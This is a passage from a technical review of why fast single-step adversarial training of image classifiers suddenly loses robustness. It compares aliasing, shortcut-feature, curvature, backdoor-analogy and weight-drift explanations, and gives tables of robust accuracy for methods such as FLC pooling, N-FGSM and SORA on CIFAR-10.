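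Patterns that are mostly low-frequency can induce the collapse, so the features that start it need not be fine detail. But these networks had ordinary strides, and their FGSM perturbations shifted from low to high frequencies after the collapse, so aliasing could still have helped them recognise the attack. Adding the same patterns to the training images of a network with FLC pooling would test this, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

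The shift weakens one piece of evidence for the aliasing hypothesis. Grabinski found that perturbations move to higher frequencies after a collapse. Here, perturbations made the same shift while the network was relying on low-frequency patterns, so high-frequency perturbations after a collapse do not imply that high-frequency image features started it.

### Filtering the images or the feature maps

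Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then removed high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 images before training. The table shows accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts:

| Training | Budget | Original images | Filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 50.6% | 49.7% |
| FGSM | 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 29.2% | 28.4% |

At 8/255, removing only a few of the highest frequencies prevented catastrophic overfitting. No cutoff worked at 16/255, although networks trained with PGD on the filtered images still achieved some robustness at that budget. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that some features stop being robust between 8/255 and 16/255. The network could then use lower-frequency features as the shortcut instead.

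To relate this result to aliasing, it helps to separate aliasing in the images from aliasing in the network. CIFAR-10 consists of photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point to their earlier finding that the shrinking left aliased detail near the top of the frequency range, and that this detail helps classification but is not robust. A network receives it as ordinary fine detail and cannot undo the aliasing, which would be there even if the network never subsampled.

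FLC pooling could therefore prevent a collapse for two reasons. It stops strides from folding high frequencies, but it also discards the band that contains the non-robust detail from the images. Filtering the images removes that detail while leaving the strides as they were. As Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe the experiment, they filtered the images before training and did not filter the FGSM perturbations added later. The network could still fold a fine attack pattern, yet it did not collapse at 8/255. That points to the detail in the images rather than the folding in the network. (Neither reason easily explains why Grabinski and colleagues' networks stayed stable when an extra path added the discarded frequencies back.)

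Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tested FLC pooling with their own training schedule. At 8/255 the network reached 45.9% accuracy under PGD, so a second group has confirmed that this kind of pooling can prevent the collapse. But at 16/255 its robust accuracy was 0.0%. They conclude that features play a role in the collapse, but that the harmful features do not always come from high frequencies or aliasing.

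The result at 16/255 makes it very unlikely that a collapse requires folding in the downsampling layers. It does not rule out a role for the aliasing that activations create, which FLC pooling does not remove. Folding in the downsampling layers is also not enough to cause a collapse, because the networks with ordinary strides trained stably on the original images at 4/255 and 6/255.

### Loss of local linearity

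FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear within the budget. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how far the loss departs from linearity by its curvature, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. When they trained on images with added patterns, curvature rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD. It levelled off under PGD, but under FGSM it jumped at the collapse and ended about 100 times as high. They saw the same two phases on the original CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. When they removed the overlap between images and patterns, curvature stayed low, so they attribute the early rise to the network combining different kinds of features.

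The loss becomes curved in a peculiar way. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes after training it at 8/255:

| FGSM budget | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 38.17% | 91.33% | 58.07% | 49.33% | 41.18% |

A step of 3/255 fooled the network on most images, while a larger step of 5/255 fooled it on fewer than one in ten. Under PGD, its accuracy was below 0.2% at every budget in the table. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has adapted to perturbations of a particular size without becoming robust to others.

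They also propose a measure called PertAlign, which compares the gradient before and after the training attack:

$$\text{PertAlign} = \cos\bigl(\nabla_x L(x'),\ \nabla_x L(x'+\delta)\bigr).$$

Here $x'$ is the image after a small random change and $\delta$ is the FGSM step. The value is 1 if the loss is linear, because the gradient is then the same everywhere. In one run, the value began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy against FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy against PGD. Pan found an earlier sign. The similarity between the training attack and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. The loss function therefore becomes less linear before most of the robustness disappears, although both changes could be stages of the same process.

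Aliasing could contribute to the curvature of the loss, but subsampling is linear and cannot create curvature by itself. Aliasing would have to fold fine patterns onto frequencies to which later nonlinear layers respond strongly. It is at least as plausible that the curvature causes the aliasing. When the loss becomes highly curved, FGSM perturbations turn into fine noise, which gives the strided layers more high-frequency content to fold.

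### Shortcuts and hidden triggers

In a backdoor attack, someone trains a network to respond to a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a collapsed network treats the FGSM perturbation as a weak trigger for the correct class. (This Zhao is not the author of the image-scaling study.) The paper compares this behavior to the effect of data poisoning that adds faint patterns to every training image, so that a network learns the patterns instead of the pictures. The induced collapse was similar, although the patterns there were in the images and not in the attack.

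Zhao and colleagues used an 18-layer ResNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Before the collapse, the FGSM perturbations for different classes were clearly distinct, but afterwards they overlapped almost completely. They infer that the network had formed a separate pathway for the attack, and that this pathway dominated the gradients while another still processed the image. The overlap is hard to reconcile with a trigger that identifies the class, but they argue that the trigger makes up only a small part of the perturbation.

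To test for such a trigger, they added a penalty meant to stop perturbations from being consistent within a class. The final network's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from zero to 14.76%. The printed formula cannot produce this effect, because it depends on the sign of the gradient, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Their code presumably uses a smoother function, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing which one.

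Their other remedy, which penalizes convolution weights far from their layer's average, gives clearer evidence. Collapsed networks contained some of these outliers. The penalty kept all three training runs stable and gave 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas ordinary weight decay and clipping did not reliably prevent the collapse.

A trigger could reach the later layers through aliasing, but this explanation doesn't require aliasing, and the weight penalty worked without any change to the strides. If the outlying weights enlarge the activations, some of the measured rise in aliasing could result from the collapse.

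### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that networks lose robustness when they stop using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help a network distinguish cars and trucks from the other eight classes in CIFAR-10, but they also raise the score of the wrong vehicle, so training may eventually discourage their use.

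Wei and colleagues measure how much a network uses the same features for different classes. They use its last layer, which multiplies each feature by a weight for each class and adds up the products. For every class, they record each feature's average contribution on attacked images. They then compute the cosine similarity of these contributions between every two classes and add up the positive values. A high total means that the classes share many features.

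With PGD training at 8/255, the score fell from 25.6 when robustness peaked to 9.0 at the end of training, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. Wei and colleagues mainly use these results to explain robust overfitting. After single-step training collapsed, the score was 2.1 and robust accuracy was near zero.

This is weak evidence about the cause of a collapse. They report only three stages of single-step training, and they computed the score on attacked images, which the collapsed network mostly misclassifies. The loss of shared features at the last layer may therefore be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. Gradual forgetting also doesn't explain why robustness disappeared within 75 batches in Pan's experiment. Aliasing appears irrelevant to this explanation. It might damage shared features before the last layer, but the score wouldn't show this because it doesn't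 measure how the network computed them.

### Weight drift that barely affects the training loss

Pan's explanation is about why training does not reverse the collapse. Every 100 batches, he saved a network's current weights and a running average of its past weights. During the collapse, the current weights' accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights' accuracy against PGD stayed between 44% and 46%.

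Pan then moved in small steps from the averaged weights $\bar{w}$ to the current weights $w$:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha(w-\bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

He recomputed the FGSM attack at each step. For pairs saved after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value along the path, but the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%. Minimising that loss therefore gives the optimiser almost no push to move the weights back. Even testing with a short PGD attack can fail to reveal the problem. Accuracy against three PGD steps rose to 86% while a ten-step attack broke the network.

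Pan resets the weights to their average when robust accuracy on a validation set drops by more than eight points. With resetting, none of four runs ended in collapse for a stronger single-step method that had previously collapsed in half of its runs. Plain FGSM training still collapsed, which Pan attributes to the weights drifting persistently in one direction and eventually moving the average too. A flat training loss explains why training does not reverse this drift, but it does not explain why the weights drift in that direction.

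Aliasing could be part of that push, or it could increase as a side effect of the drift. Pan's explanation is compatible with both possibilities but doesn't depend on either. Measuring aliasing along his interpolation paths would at least show whether it increases where robustness falls.

### Stable training with ordinary pooling

Several methods prevent the collapse by changing the attack used in training. The simplest moves each image to a random point within the budget before taking the FGSM step. N-FGSM uses more noise, up to twice the budget, and does not clip the result to the budget. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues recount that PGD training did not collapse when restricted to the corners of the allowed region, which ruled out researchers' first explanation, that random starts help because plain FGSM uses only those corners. N-FGSM works even though it makes perturbations larger on average,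 which is evidence against another proposal, that random starts help by making them smaller.

GradAlign, the gradient-consistency penalty from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, instead addresses the curvature directly. GradAlign and N-FGSM also prevented the induced collapse, but needed stronger settings when the added patterns were more prominent.

SORA adapts the length of the FGSM step. If $g$ is the gradient before the step, $p$ its sign and $g'$ the gradient afterwards, the ratio $r = p^\top g'/\|g\|_1$ equals 1 when the loss is linear. It falls when the loss curves downwards, which means that a long step may overshoot the point of highest loss. The maximum step length is

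$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-r}\right) \quad \text{for } r < 1,$$

and $\alpha_{\max}$ otherwise. SORA uses a running average of $r$ from earlier batches, so it needs no extra passes through the network. With the published settings at a budget of 8/255, $\alpha_0$ is 0.02 and $\alpha_{\max}$ is 16/255, so the limit starts to shrink when $r$ drops below about 0.68. SORA then draws a separate step length for each pixel value, anywhere between zero and $\alpha^*$, and also uses a random start.

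The table compares methods on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet-18. ATAS also adapts the step length, and MultiGrad combines gradients from several points. The figures for FLC pooling, filtered images and PGD training come from Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, who used 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. The others come from Teymourian and colleagues, who used ten steps. Small differences between the two sets of figures therefore mean little.

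| Method | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FLC pooling | 45.9% | 0.0% |
| Filtered images | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| ATAS | 41.91% | 8.86% |
| MultiGrad | 48.22% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 48.73% | 29.23% |
| SORA | 48.64% | 27.12% |
| PGD training | 50.6% | 29.2% |

At 8/255, FLC pooling is roughly comparable to the methods that leave the pooling unchanged. At 16/255, it collapses, while N-FGSM and SORA come close to PGD training. At that larger budget, SORA is slightly less robust than N-FGSM but has higher clean accuracy (67.66% vs. 61.20%).

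Under AutoAttack at 8/255, Teymourian and colleagues measured accuracies of 42.48% for random starts, 42.49% for GradAlign, 43.95% for N-FGSM and 43.83% for SORA. PGD training reached 46.15%, and plain FGSM training zero. These four single-step methods, random starts, GradAlign, N-FGSM and SORA, all beat the 36.69% that Grabinski and colleagues reported for FLC pooling, but the training schedules differed. Such details may matter a lot. In Pan's longer comparison, which used an 18-layer ResNet, plain FGSM training reached 37.28% because the protocol keeps the weights from the epoch with the best accuracy against PGD. N-FGSM and GradAlign reached about 48%, and Pan's own method reached 50.45%.

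These methods can fail too. Random starts worked on PreAct-ResNet-18 but left a WideResNet with no robust accuracy at 8/255. On an ordinary 18-layer ResNet, they averaged 14.15% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 20.01, which is consistent with one stable run and two collapses. At 16/255, Zhao and colleagues found that GradAlign collapsed in all three runs, while ZeroGrad and NuAT, two other methods that leave pooling unchanged, stayed stable in all three.

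Results also depend on the dataset. On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, N-FGSM with its usual settings had 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 35.54% for SORA and 50.70% for PGD training. Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 18.84% to 37.08%, so part of SORA's advantage is that it works without tuning. SORA's adaptive rule contributes more on PathMNIST than on CIFAR-10, where the step limit stayed at its maximum after a few early batches. SORA's success on CIFAR-10 therefore probably comes mostly from its random starts and varied step lengths.

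These methods may work by making the network alias less, since adversarially trained networks alias less than standard ones. Nobody seems to have measured aliasing during training with N-FGSM or SORA. But any such reduction would come from a better training attack, without a change to the strides. Changing the downsampling layers to remove aliasing is therefore not necessary for stable single-step training, and at 16/255 it was not enough.
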